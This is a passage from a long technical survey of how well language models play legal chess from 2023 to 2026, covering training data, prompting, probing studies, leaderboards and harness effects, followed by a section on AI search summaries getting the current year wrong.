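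### OpenAI's chess games

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper OpenAI published in December 2023, tests whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, using chess puzzles as one of its tasks. In an appendix describing the puzzles, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, all by players rated 1800 or higher.

Kreinin's remark that LLMs learned about chess "by accident" doesn't fit GPT-4, because OpenAI chose to include chess games in the training data and set a minimum rating for them.

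But the statement is about GPT-4, and OpenAI has not said the same of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. Adam Karvonen, a researcher who has trained chess models, guessed in a LessWrong comment (as karvonenadam) that it had a similar collection of games, given how well it played. The guess is reasonable and would explain why the model played better than text-davinci-003. It can't explain why the model played better than GPT-4, which also had chess games in its training data and still played badly.

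In the same appendix, OpenAI's researchers describe giving the puzzles to pretrained models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family, before any chat training or training on puzzles. The larger models found the right move more often, so scaling did improve chess play among similar models that had seen chess games.

Some people suspected that OpenAI had a more specific motive for including the data. OpenAI keeps a public repository called Evals, where anyone can propose tests for its models. In Slatton's thread, a user whom the archived copy does not name suggested that the new model was "probably" so good because someone had added a chess test to Evals six months earlier. In November 2024 the user vimbtw made the same claim in crescit_eundo's Hacker News thread *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess* and pointed to the code change that added the test. Another commenter, swiftcoder,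 suspected that OpenAI had decided chess was a benchmark worth winning and had dropped the special treatment once the press lost interest.

This is conjecture. The code change shows that a test existed, but it doesn't show that OpenAI collected games because of it. OpenAI was also probably training on chess games before anyone added the test, because the test dates from March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, and GPT-4's pretraining must have been over by then. OpenAI could still have given GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct more games afterwards.

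A third commenter, scott_w, guessed that the model recognised chess and handed the game to a conventional engine. The evidence suggests otherwise. Unlike an engine, the model broke off to write a comment, moved pinned pieces, and solved about half as many puzzles when the same position was reached through less sensible moves.

### Dynomight's experiments

In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight had 13 LLMs play chess against Stockfish on its lowest setting. Dataconomy (2024) reports that Llama 3.2 3B, a Meta model with 3 billion parameters, lost all 50 of its games. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B did only slightly better, with or without fine-tuning to follow instructions, and Qwen 2.5 72B and Command R also played poorly. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, by then more than a year old, played well.

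Dynomight proposed four explanations, which the LessWrong link post *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight* lists:

- Large enough base models (models before any fine-tuning) can play chess, but instruction tuning destroys the ability.
- GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct trained on more chess games.
- Some versions of the transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, suit chess better than others.
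- Different types of training data compete, so a model needs enough chess relative to everything else.

The Llama results suggest that tuning is not the whole explanation. If it were, the untuned 70B model should have played well, but it didn't. The gap between base and tuned versions was also much smaller in other companies' model families than in OpenAI's. However, a LessWrong reader pointed out that Dynomight had prompted the base models with an instruction, which is not how people normally use them, and that they might have played better if given a plain list of moves.

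The prompt made a large difference to how well OpenAI's chat models played. Within a week, Dynomight had published a second round of experiments, which Willison (2024) summarises in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*. They raised GPT-4o, the chat model OpenAI had released that year, almost to the level of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. The two changes to the prompt that helped most were including three examples, each showing a game so far and a valid next move, and having GPT-4o write out all the previous moves before adding its own.

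The repetition probably helps because it makes the prompt look like the training data. A chat model is asked in a conversation to name one move. Once it has copied out the game, the text ends in an unbroken list of moves that needs one more, like the PGN files it was trained on. The copying adds no information about the position. As with the fruit grids of Matsutani and colleagues, the model had an ability that the usual prompt did not bring out. Slatton's thread contains the same advice from the previous year, which is to leave out board descriptions and step-by-step reasoning and keep the prompt close to a pure list of moves.

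Chat training and prompt format are therefore a good explanation for the second gap. Slatton also mentions a claim by Boris Power, who worked at OpenAI, that GPT-4 played at around 1800. Slatton doubted this until he saw the completion model play. He then came to believe it, assuming that chat tuning had weakened the version he tested. Power published no games to support the number, so Dynomight's recovery of the skill in GPT-4o is stronger evidence.

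Prompting can bring out an ability only if the model acquired it in training, and it did not make every model good at chess. According to Willison, no model from outside OpenAI had shown any skill at chess by that time, and he thinks OpenAI's collection of games is the reason.

### Karvonen's small models

Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's training data, so much about its models is guesswork. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, avoided this problem by training two models from scratch on only 16 million Lichess games. The models had 25 and 50 million parameters, which is tiny for LLMs. They learned to predict the next character of a PGN file without being given the rules or a picture of the board.

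The smaller model made legal moves 99.6% of the time and the larger one 99.8%. Against Stockfish's lowest level, which Karvonen puts at about 1300 Elo, the smaller model won 46% of its games and the larger one 64%. He also checked a random sample of 100 games against the training data and found that by the tenth turn, none of them matched a game in it.

Training on chess games alone doesn't guarantee legal play. *The Chess Transformer* (2020) trained GPT-2, an earlier model, on chess games and needed a chess program to filter out illegal moves, which made up about 10% of the model's output.

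Karvonen then trained linear probes to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal state. For the larger model, the probes were right about 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for an untrained network of the same design. With 64 squares on a board, that is one wrong square in about every four positions. These errors would make the model's representation of the board *partial*, though very good, but some of them may come from the probes.

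He also edited the model's internal board, because being able to read the board doesn't show that the model uses it. He picked a piece that the model was about to move and erased it from the internal state, leaving the text of the game unchanged. If the model relied on its internal board, it should now choose moves that would be legal without that piece. The share of the larger model's moves that were legal without the piece rose from 40.5% before the edit to 92% after it, so the model does use the board to choose its moves.

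Karvonen published this result more than a year before Marcus wrote that he knew of no equivalent beyond Othello. Karvonen's model was trained only on chess, so Marcus could still be right about general-purpose LLMs, but the same kind of training can produce a working internal representation of the board.

Karvonen's models also help explain Carlini's puzzle about absurd histories. After 20 random opening moves, the larger model's win rate against Stockfish's lowest level fell from about 70% to 17%. This was not simply because random openings make the result a matter of chance, since in another test a stronger setting of Stockfish beat the weakest one 81% of the time with or without them. Karvonen had found that his models estimate how strong the players are, and that he could raise this estimate by adding the average difference between the internal states for strong and weak games. Doing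 so raised the win rate after random openings to 43%. Much of the loss therefore came from the model predicting the moves of weak players. But 43% is still far below 70%, and errors in the model's internal representation of the board may account for part of the rest.

Size and longer training both helped here. Doubling the parameters halved the rate of illegal moves, from 0.4% to 0.2%. *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (Karvonen, 2024), an earlier account of the project, reports that a 50-million-parameter model reached 1300 Elo after one day of training on four consumer graphics cards, and that one trained for a few more days reached 1500. That is within about 300 points of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, whose performance Karvonen calls "not magic". The comparison is rough because the ratings come from different tests, but it suggests that training on a few million games can improve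 a model's chess more than a vast increase in size without those games.

### What later models kept

Suitable data gave GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct a real but narrow skill. It carried over to new games and strange openings, so within chess it was more than a patch. Later and larger models did not inherit it in a form that an ordinary user would notice. GPT-4o needed special prompts, and as late as January 2026 *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reported that GPT-5, on its lowest reasoning setting, gave an illegal move in 33.8% of test positions. (These are single positions that the researchers selected, so the figure is not comparable with Acher's rates over whole games.)

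This is mostly good news for the specification problem, because illegal moves became rare without a new kind of system when the training data included chess games and the prompt looked like one. Karvonen's results and OpenAI's puzzles also suggest that scaling improves play once the data is there. The general limitation still holds in one respect, which is that nothing preserved the skill as OpenAI moved on to other models and uses. Someone forecasting chess ability from OpenAI's releases would have seen illegal moves in 99% of games with text-davinci-003, 32% with GPT-4 and 16% with GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which OpenAI described as having GPT-3-era abilities. Differences in training data and prompting explain that order much better than model size does.

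## Chess and reasoning models, 2024 to 2026

Reasoning models recovered the ability to play chess. They can work through the position before answering, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct continued a list of moves. By late 2026 the best reasoning models played clearly better than GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, but they still occasionally tried to make illegal moves.

The longest public series of results comes from an open leaderboard that one person runs. The copy of November 15, 2026 covers models from GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in November 2022, to Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google released four years later. Like every such test, it depends on a harness, the software that determines what a model sees, which tools it has and what happens after an error. On each turn, this harness sends the model the moves so far, any reasoning from its previous turn, and the current position, both as a board drawn in text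 characters and in FEN (Forsyth–Edwards Notation), a one-line code for what stands on each square. After an illegal move the model gets one more try, and a second illegal move loses the game.

The ratings use Glicko-2, a relative of the Elo system that also estimates each rating's uncertainty. To tie them to human play, the maintainer fixed the ratings of several chess programs in advance. These include versions of Maia, a neural network that imitates human players of a chosen strength, and a program that picks legal moves at random. The random player is rated 400, the lowest rating on the chess website Lichess, but models can fall below that, even below zero.

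| Model | Released | Reasoning effort | Rating (95% interval) | Games | Legal at first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | none | 6 (−82 to 95) | 204 | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | none | 1643 (1545 to 1741) | 118 | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | none | 220 (100 to 340) | 54 | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | none | 645 (534 to 757) | 68 | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | none | 103 (−90 to 295) | 20 | 93.1% |
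| o1 | December 2024 | not given | 148 (33 to 262) | 83 | 92.9% |
| o3 | April 2025 | not given | 1334 (1079 to 1589) | 27 | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | high | 1430 (1277 to 1582) | 39 | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | high | 2178 (1973 to 2384) | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | extra high | 501 (359 to 643) | 55 | 96.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | high | 1996 (1895 to 2096) | 61 | 99.5% |
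| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | medium | 2243 (2038 to 2449) | 13 | 99.8% |

### Reasoning on and off

OpenAI's models did not improve steadily at chess without reasoning. Their ratings rose from 6 for GPT-4 to 220 for GPT-5 and 645 for GPT-5.2, then fell to 103 for GPT-5.5. Even GPT-5.2 is about 1,000 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is rated 292 without reasoning, and the newer Opus 4.5 is rated 175. Outsiders don't know how large these models are, but if size and general training were enough to remove illegal moves, three years of new releases should have shown a clearer improvement.

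Most of these models rank below the random player, in part because it chooses from a list of legal moves and so never forfeits a game. GPT-4's first choice was illegal about one time in eight.

Reasoning raises scores substantially. The clearest evidence comes from models that the maintainer tested with and without reasoning, since switching it off presumably leaves the parameters and training unchanged. GPT-5.1 goes from 487 without reasoning to 1430 at high effort, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 175 to 1010. The amount of reasoning can matter just as much, as Gemini 3 Pro scores 623 at medium effort and 1963 at high effort. Scaling and new training data can't explain differences within a single model. Reasoning effort is a setting, so the gains come partly from drawing out abilities the model already has, although a model has to learn through reinforcement learning how to use the extra steps.

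Some reasoning models, however, rank below the random player, including o1 at 148 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from June 2025, at 345. Later models in both families score much higher, with o3 at 1334 and Gemini 3 Pro at 1963.

The top rating has since levelled off. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2178 in February 2026, and nine months of further releases have added 65 points, well within the margin of error. The cost per game fell from nearly four dollars for Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort to about 35 cents for Gemini 4 Carbon. The leaderboard converts Gemini 4 Carbon's rating to roughly 2130 on the international chess federation (FIDE) scale, the level of a very strong club player. The maintainer expects LLMs to perform below their ratings against people, who are better than programs at finding and exploiting a systematic weakness.

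The rise was also uneven. GPT-5.5 is rated 501 at its highest effort setting, more than 900 points below GPT-5.1, which is five months older. The two intervals are far apart, so chance is a poor explanation. More reasoning didn't improve GPT-5.5's rating. From low effort to extra high, its ratings are 523, 464, 378 and 501, while the cost of a game rises from about 50 cents to over four dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol, which followed in July 2026, is rated 1587 at high effort.

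### Reading a position and tracking one

The open leaderboard gives the model the current position on every turn, so a model that retained nothing between turns could still play legal chess by reading the position correctly and applying the rules. A high rating is therefore evidence that a model can read a board and calculate, but weak evidence that it can track state, because the harness computes the position from the moves.

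In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) tested both abilities by having 13 LLMs play more than 800 games in four modes. In Blitz, for ordinary models, and Standard, for reasoning models, the model is given the position in FEN and can reason before it moves. In Bullet, it is given the position but must move without reasoning. In Blindfold, it is given only the moves, as a long conversation, and has to work out the position from them.

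The researchers also took 1,000 positions from these games and asked for a single move in each, using identical positions in every mode. These are the legal-move rates when the model had no list of legal moves to choose from:

| Model | Type | Position shown | Moves only |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | reasoning | 98.0% | 86.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | reasoning | 90.7% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 85.5% | 68.7% |
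| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 82.5% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | ordinary | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | ordinary | 68.4% | 77.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | ordinary | 64.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | ordinary | 64.2% | 75.3% |

All four reasoning models made many more illegal moves when they had to track the position. They evidently knew the rules. When Liu and colleagues showed o3 a board and asked for every legal move of one piece, 98.5% of the moves it named were correct, and it found 98.5% of those that existed. Without the board, DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao tried to reconstruct it from the moves and had trouble doing so, especially in long games. This is a clear world-model failure, because the position changed and the models' version of it did not keep up. (Liu and colleagues capped answers at 16,384 tokens, so some of the failures may be reasoning that ran out of room.)

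The ordinary models, by contrast, played more legal moves when they saw no board. Liu and colleagues call some of them lazy because they mostly reacted to the last move instead of working out the position, and GPT-4.1 found strong moves less often without the board. But guesses that ignored the position would be unlikely to be legal three times out of four. It seems more likely that these models learned chess mainly from lists of moves, as GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct probably did, and can use more of what they learned when given a list of moves than when given a line of FEN.

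Another way to test whether a model tracks the game is to have it state the current position. *Tracking World States with Language Models* compares the legal moves in the predicted position with those in the real one. This weights a misplaced piece by how much it changes the legal moves, whereas comparing the two positions as text, character by character, weights every error equally. On this test too, LLMs had difficulty maintaining a coherent position over long sequences.

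ChessArena's models date from 2025 or earlier. The best models of 2026 may track a game much better than o3 did, but we can't tell from the open leaderboard.

### From illegal moves to spoiled games

Small error rates add up over a game for reasoning models too, as they did for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. If a model plays $n$ moves and each is legal with probability $p$, the chance of at least one illegal attempt is

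$$1 - p^{n}$$

provided that errors are independent, meaning that an error on one move makes an error on another neither more nor less likely. For a game of 40 moves this gives:

| Legal at first try | A model near this rate | Games with an illegal attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | 8% |
| 99.5% | GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 18% |
| 97% | GPT-5.5, high effort | 70% |
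| 86.9% | GPT-4 | more than 99% |

Raising a model's legal-move rate from 97% to 99.5% cuts the share of games with at least one illegal attempt from 70% to 18%. A model would need a rate of about 99.975%, or one illegal attempt in 4,000 moves, to bring that share below 1%.

Errors are probably not independent. A model that makes an error in a complicated position may well make another in the next, and some games have more unusual positions than others. Clustered errors affect fewer games than the formula predicts. Suppose a model never errs in nine games out of ten, but in the tenth each move has a 5% chance of being illegal. Its average legal-move rate is still 99.5%, but only about 9% of its games contain an illegal attempt.

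The samples are also too small to make the last decimal place reliable. Gemini 4 Carbon played 13 games, or perhaps 500 moves, so a legal-move rate of 99.8% means about one illegal attempt. Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, made no illegal attempts at high effort, but it played only six games. A model with a true rate of 99.5% would play that many games without an illegal attempt about 30% of the time.

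### Why one model has several ratings

Published ratings for o3 range from 758 to 1948, partly because they use different scales. Liu and colleagues started every player at 1500 and did not tie the results to human ratings. Their random player ended up with a rating of 1524, and Maia-1100, the version of Maia that imitates amateurs, with 2220. On the open leaderboard, the same two players are rated 400 and 1628.

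In the Elo system, a player rated $R$ can expect the following share of the points against an opponent rated $R_i$:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_i - R)/400}}$$

In ChessArena, o3 is rated 272 points below Maia-1100, and on the open leaderboard it is 294 points below, which gives it expected scores of about 17% and 16% against Maia-1100. o3's two ratings are about 600 points apart, but they imply almost the same strength relative to that opponent.

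None of the models in ChessArena could beat Maia-1100, but later models have done better. By November 2026, the open leaderboard had 19 entries for reasoning models above Maia-1100, counting different effort settings of the same model separately.

The harness accounts for more of the spread. In *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), the model has commands to show the board, list the legal moves and make a move, but it receives no record of earlier moves. First, 44 models each played 30 games against an opponent that moved at random. Reasoning models won an average of 45.4% of their games, and non-reasoning models won 0.7%. Of the non-reasoning models' games, 71.9% ended because the model kept giving invalid commands or moves, or used up its turns without moving.

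The strongest models then played Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable strength. o3 was rated 758 on a scale based on the website chess.com, but it played at low reasoning effort, and any game in which it timed out counted as a loss. Against the random player, it had won 90% of its games at low effort and all 30 at medium effort.

Kolasani and colleagues also varied the harness while keeping the opponent the same. They count a win as one point and a draw as half a point. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 73.3% with the standard commands, 95.0% when it saw the position in FEN instead of a board diagram, and 96.7% when the prompt already contained the board and the legal moves. Removing the list of legal moves lowered Grok 3 Mini's score from 61.7% to 36.7% but raised o4-mini's from 73.3% to 86.7%. With 30 games per setting, the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, a model's score can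 change by more than 20 percentage points even when the game and the opponent stay the same.

In Google's Kaggle Game Arena, models play each other using only text, with no tools and no checking of moves beforehand. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced more than a hundred matches for every pair of models. According to Chessdom, the organisers reported more than 40 matches per pair for the first ranking, in which o3 came first with an estimated human rating of 1686 and Grok came second with 1395.

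| Test | What o3 receives | o3's rating | What anchors the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Chess, low effort | the board on request, no earlier moves | 758 | engine levels matched to chess.com |
| Open leaderboard | the board and all earlier moves | 1334 | programs with known Lichess ratings |
| Kaggle Game Arena | text only, no tools | 1686 | estimated human rating |
| ChessArena | the board and the last ten moves | 1948 | none, all players start at 1500 |

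In February, Kelly (2026) announced in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess ranking and had improved significantly on Gemini 2.5. Google helps run this contest and makes the winning models, but the open leaderboard, which has no known connection to Google, shows the same jump.

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the widest gap between scores of any recent model. It scored 2178 on the open leaderboard. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, recorded that it led another leaderboard's reasoning list in April 2026 with 1869. It also came first on ChessBench, a benchmark by the engineer Benjamin Brumfield, but with only 1149.

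*ChessBench* (2026), a summary that Claude wrote for a York University web page, reports the ChessBench figures second-hand and concludes that today's best LLMs do not maintain an adequate internal model of the board. jonathan (2026) published the summary in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, and recounts there that Claude at first disputed the claim that chess exposes a failure of next-token prediction, then conceded after several rounds of argument. The figures therefore deserve more attention than the summary's conclusion.

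Claude's main evidence for this is an experiment in which adding a list of the legal moves to the prompt raised Claude Opus's legal-move rate from 8% to 73%. Even with the list, 27% of the moves were illegal, and losing track of the board can't explain that, since the model only had to copy a move from the list. Some other problem, perhaps with the format of the answer, must have caused many of those errors, and it could also have caused many of the errors made without the list. On the open leaderboard, every version of Claude Opus chooses a legal move on the first try at least 85% of the time.

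ChessBench also measures "coherence", the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games without any illegal move. GPT-5.4 has the highest score, 0.915, so at most 8.5% of its games contained an illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the stronger player of the two, scored 0.810, so at most 19% of its games contained one.

ChessBench also casts doubt on GPT-5.5's collapse. GPT-5.5 scores 1119 on it and GPT-5.4 scores 1029, but on the open leaderboard GPT-5.5 is hundreds of points behind GPT-5.4. Something about the open leaderboard's harness may put GPT-5.5 at a disadvantage, in which case its low rating there is partly an artefact rather than a loss of ability.

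Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025), in *ChessQA*, call existing chess tests of LLMs ad hoc and narrow, which they say makes it hard to measure how chess understanding varies with scale or later training. This criticism seems fair, because a trend pieced together from several tests would mostly reflect differences between the tests. Comparisons within one test can still be informative.

### Puzzles

*How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) tested several models on the same 1,000 puzzles, in which the model gets one position and has to find the best move. GPT-4o solved 50.1% of them, for an "adjusted Elo" of 1790, while GPT-4 solved 19.5%, for 1047. On the open leaderboard, GPT-4 is rated 6 and a later version of GPT-4o is rated −53. Both results can be right, because an illegal move in a puzzle loses only that puzzle and not a whole game. GPT-4o answered 12.7% of the puzzles with an illegal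 move, and at that rate nearly every game of 40 moves would contain at least one.

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses 100 newly generated positions because models may have seen published puzzles in training. A program played the first six moves for each side at random, and weakened versions of Stockfish finished the game. Full-strength Stockfish then searched for positions with a single best move that the weakened player had missed. Epoch AI removed positions whose solution was an obvious capture. The models receive each position in FEN and can write up to a million tokens before they answer.

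When Epoch AI published the benchmark in December 2025, no leading model had reached 40%. Five human players tried 20 puzzles each. The best two solved 75%, and the others between 40% and 50%. A player rated 2035 did as well as one rated 2400 and better than one rated 2265, so 20 puzzles are too few to rank individuals. The models scored slightly lower on the puzzles given to the humans than on the benchmark as a whole.

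Only the single best move counts as correct. A legal and sensible second-best move scores zero, as an illegal move does, so the scores mostly measure playing strength. An outside audit in October 2026 found that several Claude configurations often used up their tokens before submitting an answer, so some early scores were probably too low. Epoch AI changed the harness that month so that it prompts a model for its best move when the tokens run out.

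### Rotated and mirrored boards

A model that represents the board properly should judge equivalent positions alike. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this by asking six models to evaluate positions and then altered versions of them. The models answered in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), where +100 means White is ahead by about one pawn.

The alterations included swapping the colours, mirroring the board from left to right and rotating it. Swapping the colours should change only the sign of the evaluation. Rotation works only without pawns, because pawns move in only one direction, so that test used pawnless positions from random games. The table gives the average inconsistency between a model's two answers, in centipawns.

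| Model | Colours swapped | Mirrored | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 199 | 196 | 627 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 368 | 95 | 726 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 254 | 235 | 997 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 777 | 747 | 855 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 786 | 517 | 1,047 |
| GPT-5.1 | 217 | 181 | 2,531 |

On ordinary positions, GPT-5.1's evaluations differed from Stockfish's by 3.62 pawns on average, the second-best result of the six models, but its answers for rotated boards were 25 pawns apart. Song and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.1 memorised familiar positions by the names of their squares and has no stable representation of the board.

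The paper's table makes this doubtful. Mirroring also moves nearly every piece to a square with a different name, and GPT-5.1 was more consistent on mirrored boards than any model except Kimi. The figure of 362 is also a distance from Stockfish, while 2,531 is a distance between two of GPT-5.1's own answers, measured on different positions. A random endgame without pawns is often completely won for one side, and models may express that as +1,000 or as +30,000. One pair of answers 20,000 centipawns apart adds as much to the average as a hundred pairs 200 centipawns apart. Extreme answers probably don't fully explain GPT-5.1's high average, since it also had the most inconsistencies of more than 300 centipawns across the tests, with 1,544 against DeepSeek Chat's 552.

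The study also has some plain errors. It describes the rotation as 90 degrees in one place and 180 in another, and gives two different search depths for Stockfish. In its main example, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored a position +8,500 for White, then −30,000 after the colours were swapped. Song and colleagues call this a catastrophic failure, but by their own rule the sign should flip, so Gemini's scores favoured the right side both times and were wrong only about the margin.

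The researchers also argue that size may make matters worse, because larger models memorise more. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5.1, so the comparison can't show this. The study also doesn't give a reasoning setting for GPT-5.1, which matters a great deal because the model's rating on the open leaderboard is 487 without reasoning and 1430 with it. The researchers ran Grok with reasoning switched off.

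The same study also tested the models on 500 impossible positions, such as ones with pawns on the first row or the two kings next to each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 96% of them and GPT-5.1 rejected 90%, but DeepSeek Chat rejected only 44% and evaluated the rest as if they were possible. This simpler test is easier to interpret, because failing to notice that a position breaks the rules is better evidence of a poor model of chess than misjudging how far ahead White is.

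### What training might explain

ChessArena also shows how much a little training on chess can do. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters and one of the weakest in their tests, on conversations about chess and then on selected examples from ChessArena games. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which Stockfish checked each answer and the model earned rewards for the right format, a legal move and a strong move.

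With the position shown but no list of legal moves, the model's legal-move rate rose from 9.8% to 15.1% after the conversations, 66.3% after the games and 87.6% after reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 scored 71.6% on the same positions. With the list, the model's rating rose from 1335 to 1776, close to those of much larger reasoning models. Its accuracy at naming the piece on a given square also rose, from 36% to 79%, although the researchers had not trained it on that task.

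The model did not get larger, so scaling did not cause the improvement. The result supports the specification problem, since asking for legal moves in training produced far more of them. However, without the list the model still chose mediocre moves, and Liu and colleagues suspect that it relies partly on memorisation. The training examples and test positions both came from ChessArena games, which may have helped. The model also improved on a set of competition mathematics problems and a set of logic puzzles. This hints at transfer, but the gains could come from general practice in reasoning and may have nothing to do with tracking a board.

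A large developer could do the same at little cost, but it is unclear which have. OpenAI disclosed in 2023 that GPT-4's training data included chess games. There seems to be no comparable disclosure for o3, GPT-6 Astra or the recent Gemini models. Kelly's announcement describes how Gemini 3 reasons about piece mobility and king safety, but does not mention whether Google trained it on chess. Since 2025, a public chess ranking has given Google a reason to do so, and chess suits reinforcement learning because an engine can check every move automatically, but neither fact shows that Google used chess in training.

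The missing information about training matters most for the large jumps. Gemini went from 345 to 1963 on the open leaderboard between versions 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro, which Google released five months apart. Either better general reasoning or a few weeks of training on chess could have produced that jump. A forecaster would draw very different conclusions from these two explanations, because only better general reasoning would be expected to help in situations that nobody had thought to train on.

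## Date questions: "Is 2027 next year?"

A question about the current date needs far less calculation than chess. The right answer also changes every year, so even if a developer corrects a model's answer for one year, the model may still get the next year's wrong.

In January 2026 several well-known AI products failed a question of this kind. On January 6, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Throws Shade on Google's Gemini* (2026), a user of X posted a screenshot of a Google search for "is it 2027 next year". Google often shows an AI Overview above its search results, which is a summary written by a language model with links to web pages. This one answered that 2027 was not next year and that 2026 was. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the rival chatbot Grok, replied "Room for improvement". (The article's headline claims that Grok has the same problem, but the article gives no example.)

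About nine days later, Futurism (2026) asked Google and several chatbots the question. The table also includes an answer Mint got from Google with a slightly different query.

| System | Current year, by its answer | Next year, by its answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overview, January 6 screenshot | not stated | 2026 |
| AI Overview, Mint's altered query | 2025 | 2026 |
| AI Overview, Futurism | 2026 | 2028, with 2027 the year after that |
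| AI Overview, second answer in Futurism | 2025 "(as of early 2026)" | not stated |
| ChatGPT (5.2, free version) | 2026 | 2027, after opening with "No" |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2026 | 2027, after opening with "No" |

Gemini 3, then Google's newest model, answered correctly when Futurism asked it "about what next year is", which may not have been the same yes-or-no question. But Mint found that Google's AI Mode, a search chatbot that ran on Gemini 3, got the original question and similar ones right.

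Next year is the current year plus one, so an answer can get either the current year or the addition wrong. The answer in Mint had the wrong current year but added one to it correctly. ChatGPT, Claude and one of Futurism's overviews had the right current year but still began with "No". These errors probably have different causes.

### What Google changed

Mint reported that Google "seems to have turned off" the overview for the original query. When the reporter added "AI Overview" to the search, the overview came back and was still wrong.

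If Google did turn it off, that was a patch. It would have removed the embarrassing example without making the model any better at working out which year comes next. It would also have done less than most patches, because it hid the wrong answer without teaching the model the right one.

Mint observed that one search showed no overview and a similar search showed a wrong one. Google may have deliberately blocked the overview for the first search, but this is an inference, because Google doesn't show an overview for every search and neither Mint nor Futurism quotes the company on the matter. In mid-January, Futurism was still getting wrong overviews for "is 2027 next year", without the word "it", so any block covered little more than the exact wording.

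Mint's altered query is also not a clean unseen variant. Adding "AI Overview" makes the search engine look for pages about AI Overviews, and by then many of those pages were about this error, so a summary based on them could easily repeat it. Something similar seems to have happened later. AIChief, relaying a report by The Verge, says that the overview still sometimes placed 2027 two years away and cited Instagram and Reddit posts that had mocked the earlier answers. That page was online by June 2026, so five months of publicity had not removed the error and may have helped it persist.

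Google's AI Overview had made a similar error the year before. On May 28, 2025, Android Authority (2025) reported that the overview answered "Is it 2025?" by saying it was 2024, although it gave the right day and month. Two days later the answer was correct. Google told Android Authority that it uses such examples to update its systems and was working on an update for "this type of issue". Neowin's *Google AI Overview finally admits that it's the year 2025* (2025) mentions a Reddit user who got the right year before the fix by adding a swear word to the question.

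TechRadar's *Google AI Overview thinks it's still 2024, sometimes* (2025) found that the correction at first worked only some of the time, and judged it to be a manual fix because the new answer began "Yes, according to the provided information". That wording would also fit a better remedy, such as adding the date to the model's prompt. Either way, the correction did not prevent the same type of issue seven months later.

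AI Overviews generally became more accurate over this period. In an analysis for The New York Times, the AI company Oumi checked 4,326 Google searches. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the answers were accurate 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. The questions came from SimpleQA, a general test of factual knowledge. A famous error survived this improvement, which is the opposite of what we would expect if Google had only patched famous errors.

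### A date the model has no way of knowing

Developers fix a model's parameters before they release it, so the parameters can't contain today's date. The training cutoff, which is the last date covered by the training data, can be more than a year before the release. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), a list on a personal website, gives a cutoff of December 2025 for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, but January 2025 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026. If Gemini 3.5 Flash treats 2025 as the current year, it is wrong from the day of its release.

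A model's knowledge does not always end at a single date. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which tests for models' knowledge cutoffs, found several models with more than one partial cutoff. Some models also state a cutoff that is too early while making up events from long after their training ended.

The date therefore has to come from the prompt or a tool such as web search. When it is missing, the error is a specification problem that neither scaling nor longer training can remove.

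Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 a day before its release in November 2025, and it kept giving the year as 2024, when its pretraining data ended (Storyboard18, 2025). It was not connected to the internet at first. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* (2025), its replies accused Karpathy of trickery when he tried to correct it, but accepted the date once it had access to live information.

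Suppose someone had asked this offline version in January 2026 whether 2027 was next year. If it assumed the year was 2024, "No" would follow correctly from that wrong assumption, because 2027 would be three years away. With the date supplied, the answer is "Yes". The AI Overview in the January 6 screenshot made the same kind of error, apparently by assuming the year was 2025.

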